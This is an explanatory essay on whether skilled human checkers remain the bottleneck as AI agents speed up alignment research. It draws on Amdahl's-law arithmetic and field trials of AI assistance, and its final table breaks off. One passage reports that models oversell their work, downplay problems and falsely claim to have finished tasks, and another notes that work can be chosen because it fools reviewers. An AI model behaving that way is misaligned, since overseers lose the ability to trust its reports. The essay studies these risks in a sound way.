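# Whether Human Expertise Remains a Bottleneck as AI Speeds Up Alignment Research

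## What it would mean for human expertise to be the bottleneck

Alignment research aims to make AI systems reliably do what people intend, and to find out whether they do. For most of the field's history, people picked the problems, wrote the code, ran the experiments and argued over the results. AI agents, which are AI models that plan and carry out work using software tools, have since taken over a good part of this. Jan Leike, an alignment researcher at the AI company Anthropic, described the change in *Alignment is not solved* (2026). At the start of 2025, people still wrote most of his team's research code by hand. A year later, Anthropic's model Claude wrote almost all of it, ran standard training and evaluation jobs, and did most of the work of reading transcripts for bad behaviour.

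The laboratories intend to go further. In September 2026 OpenAI announced an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that can "carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction", according to Ammon News' *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern* (2026). The company wants a full automated researcher by March 2028. Piper (2026), in *Losing control of AI is actually the plan*, writes that if this goes to schedule, AIs will do most of the work of developing better AIs, and people will end up reading experimental results and reviewing reports. Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026) presents automation as a way for safety research to keep pace with AI development. Joe Carlsmith, in the 2025 essay *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, fears that if AI labour speeds up the building of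 more capable systems while the work of making them safe still waits on "slow, scarce humans", the humans will probably run out of time.

A bottleneck is the input whose shortage limits total output, so adding more of the other inputs helps little. If skilled people are the bottleneck in alignment research, a laboratory that starts another thousand agents will get many more experiments but not much more knowledge about whether its models are safe. If they are not, progress depends mainly on computing power, and training more human researchers helps little. Expertise here means domain expertise, which is command of the subject a task is about, not skill in programming or in getting good answers from a chatbot.

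### The stages of research and the arithmetic of speeding one up

A piece of research has five stages: choosing a problem, designing a test, carrying it out, checking the result, and deciding what it implies. Suppose a team wants a language model to flatter its users less. Someone has to decide that flattery deserves the effort more than some other fault, and someone has to work out which conversations would reveal it and what to compare them with. The team then writes the code and trains the model. Next, someone has to check whether the code did what the write-up describes, and whether the improvement came from the new method or from one lucky run. Last, someone has to judge whether a better test score means the model will be frank with people in situations nobody tested.

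In practice the stages overlap. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, point out that even seemingly routine work such as automated red-teaming (using one AI to provoke another into misbehaving) requires deciding which behaviours to look for, how to build the scenario and how to interpret the results. An agent assigned only to execute the work still makes dozens of such choices.

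Still, the division allows a useful calculation, which computer engineers know as Amdahl's law. Let p be the share of total working time that goes to the part AI accelerates, and s the factor by which AI accelerates it. Then

speedup = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Take a project of 100 hours: 10 for choosing the problem and designing the test, 70 for execution, 20 for checking and interpretation. AI makes the execution 20 times faster, so p is 0.7 and s is 20. The 70 hours shrink to 3.5, the project takes 33.5 hours, and the speedup is about 3. Checking took a fifth of the time before and now takes about 60% of it. Some variations on the same project show where further effort pays:

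| Change | Choosing | Execution | Checking | Total hours | Speedup | Checking's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 70 | 20 | 100 | 1.0 | 20% |
| Execution 20 times faster | 10 | 3.5 | 20 | 33.5 | 3.0 | 60% |
| Execution 40 times faster | 10 | 1.75 | 20 | 31.75 | 3.1 | 63% |
| Execution 20 times faster, checking twice as fast | 10 | 3.5 | 10 | 23.5 | 4.3 | 43% |
| Execution 20 times faster, checking takes twice as long | 10 | 3.5 | 40 | 53.5 | 1.9 | 75% |

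Doubling the speed of checking would save a lot of time, but doubling the agents' speed again would save almost none, and even instant execution would leave 30 hours. The last row also matters because a reviewer may well need longer to check work that another person or an AI produced.

Very large speedups therefore require AI to do nearly all the work. In *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), an AXRP podcast episode from his time at OpenAI, Leike said he would want 99 or 99.9% of tasks automated to multiply research output by 10, 100 or 1,000. His figures roughly match the formula, which limits the speedup to 10 times when 90% of the time is automated, 100 times at 99%, and 1,000 times at 99.9%.

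Reports from Anthropic show the kind of gap the formula would predict. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the company's engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025. But METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimated that the company's benchmark scores rose as much in one year as they would previously have risen in two, Salvaggio (2026) reports in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*. METR attributed 80% of that acceleration to AI help with coding, "with substantial uncertainty", and Anthropic redacted the evidence that METR had found most useful. The gap between an eightfold rise in code and a doubling in the pace of progress is only suggestive, because quantity of code is a poor measure of work done and benchmark scores also depend on computing power.

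The formula also has a weakness, because it assumes that people won't reorganise a project when one part becomes much easier. Leike argues in *Alignment is not solved* that when execution takes little effort, it can substitute for research taste, the skill of choosing problems, designing experiments and interpreting results. A team could let models try many things, including some that a researcher with taste would have skipped, then filter the findings and have the models replicate the interesting ones many times. He also says that decisions of taste take up only a very small fraction of his team's research time, so automating the rest would give the team great leverage even if taste stayed human. The arithmetic is right, at least while that fraction stays small. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan predicts that people will hand AI whatever they understand well enough to specify as a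 task and keep the hard-to-formalise work between tasks, "so there will still be a human bottleneck". He thinks this is good because people can exercise control at those points.

### Checking time and checking skill

Counting the hours spent on checking leaves out differences in skill between checkers. Suppose agents submit 100 results, of which 10 are sound. A skilled checker who accepts 90% of the sound results and 10% of the unsound ones would pass 9 of each, so half of the results the laboratory then relies on would be sound. A weaker checker who also accepts 90% of the sound results but 30% of the unsound ones would pass 9 sound and 27 unsound results, so only a quarter would be sound, even if both checkers spent the same number of hours.

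The quality of the accepted work also depends on the quality of the work submitted. If the agents produce 1,000 results and still only 10 are sound, the skilled checker accepts 9 sound results and 99 unsound ones, despite being as skilled as before. If the agents improve so that 50 results in every 100 are sound, even the weaker checker accepts 45 sound results and 15 unsound ones, so three quarters of the accepted work is right. Better generation (producing candidate ideas, code, proofs or papers) can therefore make up for weaker verification (checking whether a piece of work is correct and shows what its maker says it shows), but simply generating more cannot.

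A shortage of skill in checking research is harder to fix than a shortage of time, which hiring or better summaries can ease. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* gives some reason to worry about skill. It reports that models oversell their work, play down problems and stop early while claiming to have finished, mostly on larger and more difficult tasks. This is based on the author's experience of using the models, not on a measured rate. If it holds generally, though, unsound results will come with confident write-ups, and a reader without the relevant knowledge will have little else to judge them by.

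Skill at checking work comes partly from doing it. The proposal *benchmarking real work* relies on this by asking software engineers to grade an agent's attempt at a job they have just finished themselves, which takes them far less effort than grading from scratch. An expert who no longer does the work would lose that advantage.

### What "experts gain more" can mean

Many studies ask whether AI helps novices or experts more, and the answer can depend on whether gains are measured in percentages or in units of work. Suppose AI raises a novice's weekly output from 10 units to 16 and an expert's from 30 to 39. The novice has the larger percentage gain (60% versus 30%), but the expert gains more units (9 versus 6). The expert now produces 2.4 times as much as the novice, down from three times as much, while the difference between them has grown from 20 units to 23.

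Which figure matters depends on the decision. A manager who has one licence and wants the most extra output would give it to the expert. A manager who wants to know how many novices it takes to match an expert should look at the ratio. Neither figure shows whether the expert has become dispensable. That depends on how the novice with AI compares with the expert without it, and here the novice, at 16, is still far below the expert, at 30. The answer would be different if the novice had reached 38. The scoring scale also matters, because on a scale that stops at 40, an expert who starts at 30 can show a gain of at most 10.

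AI can replace expertise or make it more valuable. It replaces expertise to the extent that results come out much the same whoever uses the tool. It makes expertise more valuable when experts using AI outperform novices using AI by more than they did before either had it. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) reviews economic models of both cases. David Autor, for example, thinks AI can supply "expertise on tap", letting people of middling skill do what once took elite training. Ajay Agrawal and colleagues treat AI as a substitute for the effort and skill of implementation, and as a complement to the judgement needed to see where an improvement is possible. Both effects can occur in one job. In the 100-hour project, skill in writing experiment code loses most of its value, while skill in checking becomes worth more per hour than before.

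### Tasks that are easy to judge and tasks that are not

The skill needed to check a task depends on how one can tell whether it was done well. Bowkis and colleagues, who work at the UK government's AI Security Institute, place research tasks on a spectrum from crisp to fuzzy. A crisp task, such as proving a theorem or writing the code for an experiment, has clear criteria that experts agree on. A fuzzy task, such as working out what a paper implies, lacks such criteria, and reasonable experts may disagree about it. Fuzziness alone does little harm, since people can reliably recognise a picture of a bus even though nobody can write down exactly what makes it one. The harm comes from hard-to-supervise tasks, which are fuzzy tasks on which human judgement is systematically wrong. Bowkis and colleagues cite the aether, a supposed medium for light waves. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed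 in it without good evidence, so adding more reviewers would not have corrected the mistake.

A third label, "outcome-gradable," describes tasks whose results an automatic score can judge without human opinion. The term comes from *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in which a team of agents worked on a training problem graded on a hidden test set. Some tasks are both crisp and outcome-gradable, but a task can be one without the other. Mathematicians can agree on whether a proof in ordinary prose is right, but one of them has to read it. A deception benchmark produces a score without a human reader, but whether a better score means a more honest model is a very fuzzy question.

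People have found ways to grade a good deal of alignment research by its outcomes. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had their agents work on deception, flattery and similar faults because public benchmarks for these already existed. Such work still needs human judgement, but the judgement comes earlier, when somebody chooses the score. Wen and colleagues conclude that the key bottleneck is shifting from proposing and executing ideas to designing evaluations that agents can improve on without merely fitting the test.

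The remaining work is the part nobody knows how to score. Leike concedes in *Alignment is not solved* that his team spent much of 2025 on hard fuzzy tasks and made almost no progress. Carlsmith distinguishes empirical alignment research, where further experiments can settle many disputes, from conceptual research, where people can only think and argue and never get to see the answer. Cotton-Barratt (2026), in *Three types of automated alignment work*, makes a similar division and adds direct work on particular AI systems, such as preparing their training data. He regards the empirical kind as the most obvious fit for present AI. Much of the disagreement about human expertise is therefore about how much conceptual research safety requires. According to Carlsmith, some people think conceptual research is basically the only kind that matters, while others think it is basically irrelevant. He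 is cautiously optimistic that building an AI as good as the best human alignment researchers will not require major conceptual advances that cannot be tested.

### Whether checking is easier than producing

Hopes for automated alignment research depend heavily on the principle that evaluation is easier than generation, which Leike set out in *Why I’m optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022). In a large class of computational problems, a proposed solution is quick to check but, most computer scientists believe, can be very slow to find. Spectators can see who is winning a match they could never play in. Research seems to work the same way. A paper for the machine-learning conference NeurIPS takes more than 1,000 hours to write, and its four reviewers spend perhaps 12 hours on it in total. Even so, when separate committees judged the same papers, they agreed on acceptance or rejection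 77% of the time.

That last figure is weaker support than it looks, because two committees that each accepted a quarter of the papers at random would agree on 62.5% of them. Agreement also shows only that reviewers share a standard, not that the papers they accept are correct.

Leike himself lists exceptions to the claim that evaluating work is easier than producing it. Forging a signature can be easier than detecting the forgery, and cryptography depends on tasks like this. He leaves open how much of evaluation's advantage remains when the checker cannot test the work. If code might be malicious, running it is no longer safe, and rewriting it from scratch could be easier than finding the hidden flaw. A commenter on his earlier essay *A minimal viable product for alignment* made a more basic objection, that selecting work because it looks promising to a reviewer also selects work that fools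 the reviewer, in which case evaluation is not easier.

Aaron Scher, in *Note on something from the superalignment section*, accepts that checking may well be somewhat easier than producing, but questions whether the difference is large enough to change how much alignment research people can safely hand over. The rows of the table for the 100-hour project differ in how much easier checking is, and no one can work out from a general principle which row applies.

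### The thesis that verification becomes scarce

If generation gets cheap and verification does not, economics suggests that verification will become the scarce and valuable input. Catalini and colleagues build a model of the whole economy around this idea. In their model the cost of automating a task falls as computing power and recorded knowledge grow. The cost of verifying it follows a different rule:

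cost to verify = w × t / S

Here S is the checker's stock of experience, w is the wage for that experience, and t is the time it takes to find out whether the work is right, which is milliseconds for a compiler error and years for a venture investment. Experience makes checking quicker. But if wages rise faster than experience does, the best checkers are also the most expensive per task, and firms will ration them. The model counts only the agents' verified work as useful output. The rest falls into what the paper calls the "Runaway Risk Zone", where work is cheap to automate but too expensive to check, and competition pushes firms to use it unchecked.

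The supply of checkers may shrink as well. People become experts by doing routine work first, so automating that work keeps the next generation from gaining expertise. In support, Catalini and colleagues cite a finding by Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues of a 16% relative decline in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI. That finding is about employment, and it is too early to know whether fewer young workers now will mean fewer capable checkers in ten years.

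In the model, checking counts as execution once it becomes measurable, as when an automatic test replaces a programmer's inspection. Verification is then, by definition, whatever machines cannot yet measure, so it is not surprising that it stays scarce. To make the thesis falsifiable, one has to specify the checking task in advance and see whether it still needs skilled people after the tools improve.

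The main objection is that checking can be automated too. Catalini and colleagues include this possibility in their model, but argue that an AI checker and an AI worker tend to share blind spots, so the apparent rate of verification rises while the true rate may fall. In the earlier example, the laboratory could send the 100 results through two checkers, each of which accepts 90% of the sound results and 10% of the unsound ones, and keep only what both accept. If the checkers' mistakes are independent, about 8 sound results and 1 unsound one survive, so 90% of the accepted work is sound. If the second checker makes exactly the same mistakes as the first, 9 sound and 9 unsound results survive, the same as with one checker, and the laboratory becomes more confident in work that is no more reliable. Real AI checkers will fall somewhere between these cases. The model assumes strong correlation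 and does not measure it.

AI can help human checkers without replacing them. In a 2023 talk, *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, Leike observed that confirming a bug someone has pointed out is easier than finding it. A model that flags suspicious lines may let a person of ordinary skill catch bugs that only an expert would have caught alone. The thesis would be seriously weakened if novices with such help, or AI checkers by themselves, rejected unsound work about as well as experts do, in cases where the truth later became known. It would gain support if the supply of candidate results kept rising while the number that proved sound on expert inspection barely changed.

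## Office-work trials: when novices gain most from AI, and when they do not

The best evidence against the view that AI favours experts comes from customer support. In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025) studied 5,172 people who answered technical questions by chat for a large software company. Most worked in the Philippines, and their customers were small American businesses. The company gave some of these workers an assistant built on one of OpenAI's GPT language models, mainly in the autumn and winter of 2020–21. It suggested replies and links to technical documents, which they could use, edit or ignore.

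Managers decided who would be trained on the assistant and when, so access was not random. Because training places were scarce, colleagues on the same team started at different times. Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared the change in each worker's output after getting the assistant with the change over the same months among workers without it. This comparison could overstate the assistant's effect if managers picked people who were about to improve anyway. However, 22 workers who got the assistant in an earlier randomised pilot showed similar gains.

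On average, workers with the assistant solved 15% more problems per hour, a rise of 0.30 on a base of 1.97. Those who had been in the job for less than a month solved 0.7 more per hour, while those with more than a year's experience gained nothing. The least skilled fifth of workers solved 36% more problems, while the most skilled fifth solved no more than before, and the quality of their chats fell slightly. Novices therefore gained more both in percentage terms and in the number of problems solved. Workers with two months' experience and the assistant also did as well as workers with more than six months' experience and no assistant, so the tool replaced at least four months of practice.

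### How a tool can pass on expertise

Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest this happened because the assistant spread the habits of the best workers. Its makers trained it on past chats, labelled by how well they turned out and by whether the company rated the worker a top performer. Good support workers, for example, often ask more questions before diagnosing the problem. That habit is hard to put in a manual, but it shows up in transcripts. Novices can pick it up by following the assistant's suggestions, whereas top performers already do most of what it suggests.

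Some of the evidence fits this account. After workers got the assistant, the weaker workers' writing changed more than the stronger workers', and the two groups' chats became more alike. The assistant also saved workers more time on the kinds of problem they had met least often (15%) than on those they knew best (10%). Brynjolfsson and colleagues call the evidence from chat wording only suggestive, because the wording would also change if customers asked about different things.

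If the account is right, the experts did their essential work before the novices opened the tool. One set of good transcripts can serve any number of new workers, so skilled people no longer limit how many routine problems the company can solve in a day, though they would still matter for problems that nobody has solved yet. Top performers followed the suggestions more often over time, even though their own chats got slightly worse. Brynjolfsson and colleagues worry that later versions of the tool will have less original expert work to learn from, but they did not see the supply of such work decline during the study.

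The study also offers some evidence on Catalini and colleagues' fear that automating routine work stops beginners from becoming experts. During outages of the assistant, people who had used it for about three months still finished chats faster than they had before they got it. Workers who had followed its suggestions closely from the start showed this improvement, but those who had mostly ignored them did not. So the novices seem to have learned something. But outages were rare, and the estimates are noisy and cover only the length of chats, not whether the worker solved the problem.

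In an earlier experiment, *Experimental evidence on the productivity effects of generative artificial intelligence*, Noy and Zhang (2023) paid 453 professionals to write press releases, short reports and delicate emails, and gave a random half access to ChatGPT for the second of two tasks. Other professionals graded the results without knowing who had used ChatGPT. The group with ChatGPT took 40% less time, and its grades were 18% higher. People who had done badly on the first task gained one or two points on a seven-point scale, while people who had done well kept their grades and saved about ten minutes.

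Without ChatGPT, people who wrote well the first time tended to write well the second time, with a correlation of 0.41 between the two grades, but the correlation fell to 0.14 with ChatGPT. It is fairly clear from the drafts, which Noy and Zhang recorded every minute, that skilled and weak writers using ChatGPT were handing in more or less the same text. A third of the ChatGPT group reported submitting its first answer untouched. About half reported editing it, but most of these people worked for no more than two minutes after pasting it in. Longer editing did not bring better grades, and people who used ChatGPT scored no higher on average than its raw output did.

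There, AI replaced skill about as completely as an experiment could show, but Noy and Zhang chose tasks that favored this result. The writing was fairly generic, a short prompt could fully describe each task, and participants did not need precise facts or knowledge of a particular company. If graders had needed to check every claim, or if a good answer had depended on what a client said last week, the two minutes of editing might have mattered a great deal.

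### When accepting the answer does harm

*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, by Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues (2023), reports an experiment on consultants' use of GPT-4. According to Brynjolfsson and colleagues' summary, access to the model improved the quality of answers on management-consulting tasks within its abilities, and less skilled consultants accounted for most of the improvement. On a task chosen to lie beyond the model's abilities, consultants who used it did worse than those who did not.

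A tool that helps with one task can therefore mislead people on another. But an average loss doesn't show whether more skilled users were better at rejecting the model's answer. An experiment with small businesses in Kenya comes closer to answering that question.

Otis, Clarke and colleagues (2024), in *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, recruited 640 business owners, whose ventures ranged from fast-food stalls to poultry farms. A random half could ask a GPT-4 adviser questions over WhatsApp, and the other half received a standard business guide, which hardly anyone used. The adviser answered each question with three to five suggestions, and the average owner received nearly two dozen suggestions. Over the next two months, the researchers asked both groups about their revenues and profits.

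On average, the adviser had no detectable effect. But among owners whose businesses had been doing worse than the median, those with the adviser ended up nearly 10% behind comparable owners without it, according to the final version of the study, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*. Among the stronger businesses, the adviser may have raised performance by more than 15%, though the evidence for this gain is weaker than the evidence for the loss. After correcting for multiple comparisons, Otis and colleagues report a p-value of 0.02 for the weaker businesses and 0.09 for the stronger ones, so by the usual standard the gain could be due to chance.

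Both groups asked similar questions and got similar advice, but they acted on different parts of it. *How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest* (2026), the same team's article for managers, reports that the weaker owners were especially likely to cut prices and spend more on advertising. These generic changes reduced their margins or raised their costs without bringing in enough new business. The stronger owners picked ideas that fitted their situation. For example, a cybercafe owner began renting out gaming accessories, and a car-wash owner started selling cold drinks to waiting customers.

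Otis and colleagues conclude that the difference came from judgement. That is the most likely reading of the data, but it rests on exploratory analysis of messages and of the changes owners reported making.

Stronger businesses may also have had more money to carry out a good idea, or been better able to survive a bad one. Profit is only a rough sign of an owner's expertise, especially when the median owner was 26 and had been in business for a year.

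### Why the trials disagree

These results are consistent if novices gain most where they can use the tool's answer unchanged, and experts gain most where the user has to select, correct or reject it. Otis and colleagues give a version of this explanation. They argue that in most earlier experiments, the suggestions for a given task were all helpful or all harmful, so it made little difference which ones a person followed. The AI adviser in their own study gave both good and damaging suggestions.

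A made-up example shows why the mix of good and bad advice matters. Suppose an adviser offers a business owner ten ideas, and the owner can follow only one. If each idea would raise profits by 5%, the owner's judgement makes no difference. If five would raise profits by 15% and the other five would lower them by 5%, the average is still a 5% gain, but an owner with good judgement gains 15% and one with poor judgement loses 5%. So a model's higher average score does not show that its users need less expertise. Whether they do depends on how much its good and bad answers differ, and on who can tell them apart.

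The speed of feedback probably matters too. A support worker sees within minutes whether a reply has helped, whereas a shopkeeper who cuts prices may wait weeks to find out, and by then other things have changed. Much of alignment research is more like the shopkeeper's case. An agent can propose a dozen reasonable-sounding experiments, and a team that picks the wrong one may learn this late or never.

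The customer-support study fits the explanation less neatly than it first appears to. Workers followed only 38% of the assistant's suggestions on average, so they were constantly selecting, yet novices still gained most. Stricter selection did not seem to help. The fifth of workers who followed the fewest suggestions in their first month became about 10% more productive, while the fifth who followed the most gained close to 25%. Those who followed more may have differed in other ways. Still, the pattern suggests that most suggestions were good enough that accepting one too many did little harm. The system also offered none when it lacked the data. "As it stands" therefore has to mean that a user can accept answers without much risk, even if users don't accept them all.

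### Later trials

A randomised trial at the Chinese retailer Alibaba supports the half of the explanation about novices. In *Generative AI in Action*, Ni, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied 5,940 customer-service workers, all with less than a year in the job, during four weeks in early 2024. About half got an assistant that suggested a diagnosis of the customer's problem and a solution. These workers sent its suggestions unedited about three times as often as they edited them first. On a five-point scale, access to the assistant raised customers' ratings of the weakest fifth of workers by 0.81 points and lowered ratings of the best fifth by 0.28. The weakest workers with the assistant still averaged only 2.98, well below the 4.01 that the best had earned before it was introduced.

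Ni and colleagues found little sign that the best workers lost ground by accepting poor suggestions. These workers used the assistant in 18% of their chats, against 39% for the weakest. When they did use it, they spent longer in other customers' chats, replied more slowly, and had more customers come back within ten minutes. The tool seems to have disrupted a routine that already worked, a problem that has little to do with how well they judged its answers.

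The best workers were not clearly better than the weakest at judging the AI's suggestions. They used 19.7% of suggestions that matched the type of problem they eventually recorded and 15.5% of those that did not, a gap of 4.2 percentage points. The weakest workers used 40.4% and 37.0%, a gap of 3.4 points. Matching the type of problem is a crude test of a suggestion, but the result is a reason not to assume that people who do a job well will also be good at checking an AI's attempt at it.

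In the Alibaba trial, the assistant's benefit also depended on how it was measured. The assistant raised customers' ratings slightly on average, but customers were just as likely to return with the same problem within three days. Ni and colleagues point out that the company's rules on what workers could offer had not changed.

Anand and Idan (2026) challenge the role of expertise more directly in *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide*. They randomly assigned people comparable to early-career office workers to study a technical subject on their own, either with a language model or with traditional resources. Access to the model improved performance on average. Skill in drawing out, filtering and verifying the model's answers predicted who gained, while university grades and prior knowledge of the subject did not. People with little of this skill gained little, and some did worse than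 they would have without the model.

This supports the idea that users differ in how well they select and check, but it undermines the assumption that domain expertise makes people good at doing so. Since the participants were all learning the subject, the trial may be weak evidence about people who have spent ten years in a field. But Anand and Idan also found that giving participants conceptual maps of the subject made their results less unequal. A better procedure may therefore fix some of what looks like a shortage of judgement, and it is much quicker to supply than ten years of experience.

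Most of these trials, including some published in 2025 and 2026, used models that are now several generations old. Noy and Zhang's participants had GPT-3.5, the Kenyan owners had GPT-4, and the Alibaba assistant dates from 2023. Newer models make fewer mistakes and can look up facts, so novices will be able to safely use their answers for more office tasks. The Kenyan adviser was weak partly because it lacked information about the business it was advising, and Otis and colleagues suggest that giving such a tool an owner's accounts and market conditions could help it avoid generic advice. Repeating their trial with a current model and that information would show whether the weaker owners still do worse with AI advice.

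## Programming: who gets more done with AI, and who checks the result

AI should help novices more with programming than with running a small business. Crashes expose some faults within seconds and automatic tests catch many others, so a beginner can reject a lot of bad AI code without understanding why it is bad. But code can pass every test and still open a security hole, duplicate work elsewhere in the project, or make later changes harder. If novices gain most when they can use an answer unchanged, and experts gain most when answers must be selected and corrected, programming should show both patterns. Programming is also closely related to alignment research, since most alignment experiments consist of code.

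Much of the evidence comes from GitHub, a website where developers store code and work on it together. Researchers usually count commits (saved changes to a project) and pull requests (bundles of changes submitted for others to review). These counts are easy to collect, but they don't measure whether a change was worth making.

### Junior and senior developers

Two large studies have conflicting findings about which programmers gain from AI. *Who is using AI to code?* (Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues, 2026) examined more than 30 million commits by 160,097 developers. It estimates that AI writes 29% of new Python functions in the United States and that this has raised developers' quarterly output by 3.6%. Senior developers became more productive and moved more readily into new kinds of software, while early-career developers showed no significant benefit.

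Code on GitHub is rarely labeled as human-written or AI-written, so Daniotti and colleagues (2025 preprint) trained a classifier to tell the difference. They took Python functions from 2018, before capable coding models existed, had one language model describe each function in English, and had another write a new function from the description. This gave them pairs of functions that did the same job, one written by a person and one by AI. Given a random function of each kind, the classifier scores the AI-written one higher about 96% of the time.

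They then compared each developer's output between quarters of heavier and lighter AI use. This controls for lasting differences between developers, such as talent, but not for changes in one developer's circumstances. Someone who starts a new project may write more code and use more AI. The preprint acknowledges that the design "is not optimized for identifying causal effects".

Less experienced developers used AI more. In the preprint's American data for 2024, newcomers to GitHub used AI for 41% of their code and the most experienced developers for 28%. Daniotti and colleagues inferred in the preprint that AI would narrow the gap between junior and senior developers, other things being equal. In the published version, they warn that it may widen the gap. A group's AI use is evidently a poor guide to how much it gains. But "no significant benefit" could still mean a modest one, because when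 the average effect is only 3.6%, only a very precise estimate can distinguish a small gain from none.

*The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) analyses experiments at Microsoft, Accenture and an unnamed Fortune 100 company. Each company gave a random subset of its developers an assistant that suggests code as they type. Across 4,867 developers, the assistant raised the number of completed tasks by 26%. The standard error is 10.3 percentage points, so the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 6% to 46%. According to MIT Sloan, less experienced developers were more likely to adopt the assistant and gained more from it.

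These experiments are better evidence of cause and effect than the GitHub study because the assistant was assigned at random. The settings also differ. A junior employee gets tasks from a manager and help from colleagues, while a junior volunteer on an open-source project must first find something useful to do. An assistant that completes lines of code helps people write code but not find tasks, which could explain why the results disagree, although neither study tests this.

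In more recent data, less established developers also appear to gain more from AI. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed more than 100,000 GitHub developers through three generations of tools between 2022 and 2026. They matched each adopter with someone who had been similarly active in the same week a year earlier. Autocomplete raised commits by about 40%. Agents that work alongside the developer brought the cumulative rise to 140%, and agents that work alone on an assigned task brought it to 180%. The effects were larger for less active developers, but low activity is only a rough sign of inexperience, since a senior engineer may rarely publish code. A bigger percentage gain from a low base can also mean fewer extra commits.

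On quantity of code, then, the evidence leans towards novices. Whether the extra code was any good is a separate matter.

### METR's trials with experienced developers

METR studied only experienced developers and measured how long their work took. Between February and June 2025, it recruited 16 people from major open-source projects, who provided 246 tasks from their own to-do lists, most of them an hour or two long. For each task, METR randomly chose whether the developer could use AI. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%).

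The developers did not notice the slowdown. On average they overestimated AI's effect on their time by 40 percentage points, according to a later survey report (METR, 2026), even though they knew their own projects far better than any outsider. An expert who already knows what to write probably gains little from an AI draft and can lose time prompting, waiting and correcting, which may explain the slowdown. The trial included no novices, so it cannot show whether they would have done better.

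In August 2025 METR began a second trial with newer tools and 57 developers, 10 of them from the first trial. The developers submitted more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) found that returning developers took 18% less time with AI (interval from 38% less to 9% more) and new recruits took 4% less (interval from 15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include no effect.

METR considers these estimates unreliable, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and 30% to 50% of participants said they held back tasks they didn't want to risk doing without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably led more developers to decline.

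A trial can badly underestimate the time AI saves if developers leave out the tasks it helps with most. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take four hours without AI. AI cuts five of them to one hour each and makes no difference to the other five, so the true saving is 15 hours out of 40, or 37.5%. If the developer submits only the five tasks that AI doesn't speed up, the trial will find no saving.

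Recording time was also harder than before, because some developers worked on something else while an agent ran, which made it unclear which hours belonged to which task. One participant completed none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI.

In *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, TFD (2026), an outside analyst, tried to estimate how much the missing tasks matter. TFD found a 6% speedup across the whole sample, with 12% on tasks where developers had predicted, before random assignment, that AI would save them at least an hour, and 5% on the rest. The developer who benefited most was 25% faster. The estimate rose to 20% when TFD assumed that half the relevant tasks and developers were missing and that their gains resembled the highest ones in the data.

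TFD chose these assumptions to favour a large effect, but even they may be too low. One participant told METR about avoiding issues that would take 20 hours by hand but that AI could finish in two. That would be a time saving of 90%, well above anything the analysis used. The data cannot show whether this estimate is right, and if it is as inaccurate as the developers' judgements in early 2025, the saving could be much smaller.

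METR has since surveyed 349 technical workers, from February to April 2026, about the value of their work as well as their speed. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI but creating only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on how METR worded the question. The gap may be partly because people use AI for jobs that were not worth doing before, such as building an interactive dashboard for data they could have read in a table. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. METR could inspect public work by two of them and is confident that both overstated their gains.

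METR's newest trial avoided the refusal problem by giving every participant AI. *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which participants had eight hours of active work to make a model-training script run faster, using either Anthropic's Opus 4.6 or its newer Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speedup of 1.8 times. A better model therefore seems to save skilled people a lot of time, at least on a task with a clear score.

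The pilot compares two models, so it doesn't show how either group would have done without AI, or how much the participants' own skill contributed. METR could use the same design to test the contribution of skill if it also recruited beginners. If beginners matched researchers when both used the newer model, that would be strong evidence that expertise no longer matters for this sort of engineering.

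### Domain expertise in Claude Code sessions

AI agents take instructions in ordinary language, so people who cannot write code can use them to program. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 sessions that about 235,000 people ran with the company's agent, Claude Code, between October 2025 and April 2026.

Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 4.6 read each transcript and rate the user's expertise in the task on a five-point scale from novice to expert. It based the rating on how precisely users framed their directions, what they asked Claude to verify, and whether they corrected Claude more often than it corrected them. Job titles did not count, so an accountant who doesn't know Python can rate as an expert by specifying the right bookkeeping rules for a script and spotting the case the script gets wrong. A senior engineer asking a first question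 about an unfamiliar programming language rates as a beginner.

The model also listed the decisions in each session and judged who had made them. People made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build and when to call it finished, but only about 20% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change and what code to write.

Claude did more work per instruction for experts. A typical novice's prompt led to five actions and 600 words of output, compared with 12 actions and 3,200 words for an expert's. Much of this difference seems to come from the tasks experts bring. When Anthropic held constant the type and value of the task, the month, the user's occupation and the model family, each step up the expertise scale added only 9% more actions and 13% more output. Over the four steps from novice to expert, this adds up to roughly 40% more actions and 60% more output, while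 the raw differences were 140% and over 400%.

Experts' sessions also had better outcomes. Anthropic counts a session as a verified success if the model classifies the user as having achieved their goal and the transcript contains firm evidence, such as passing tests or committed code. A session "hits trouble" if the transcript shows errors, failed tests, repeated attempts or a dissatisfied user. The rates below compare sessions of the same type, estimated value, subject and month, by people in the same broad occupational group.

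| Outcome | Novices | More expert users |
|---|---|---|
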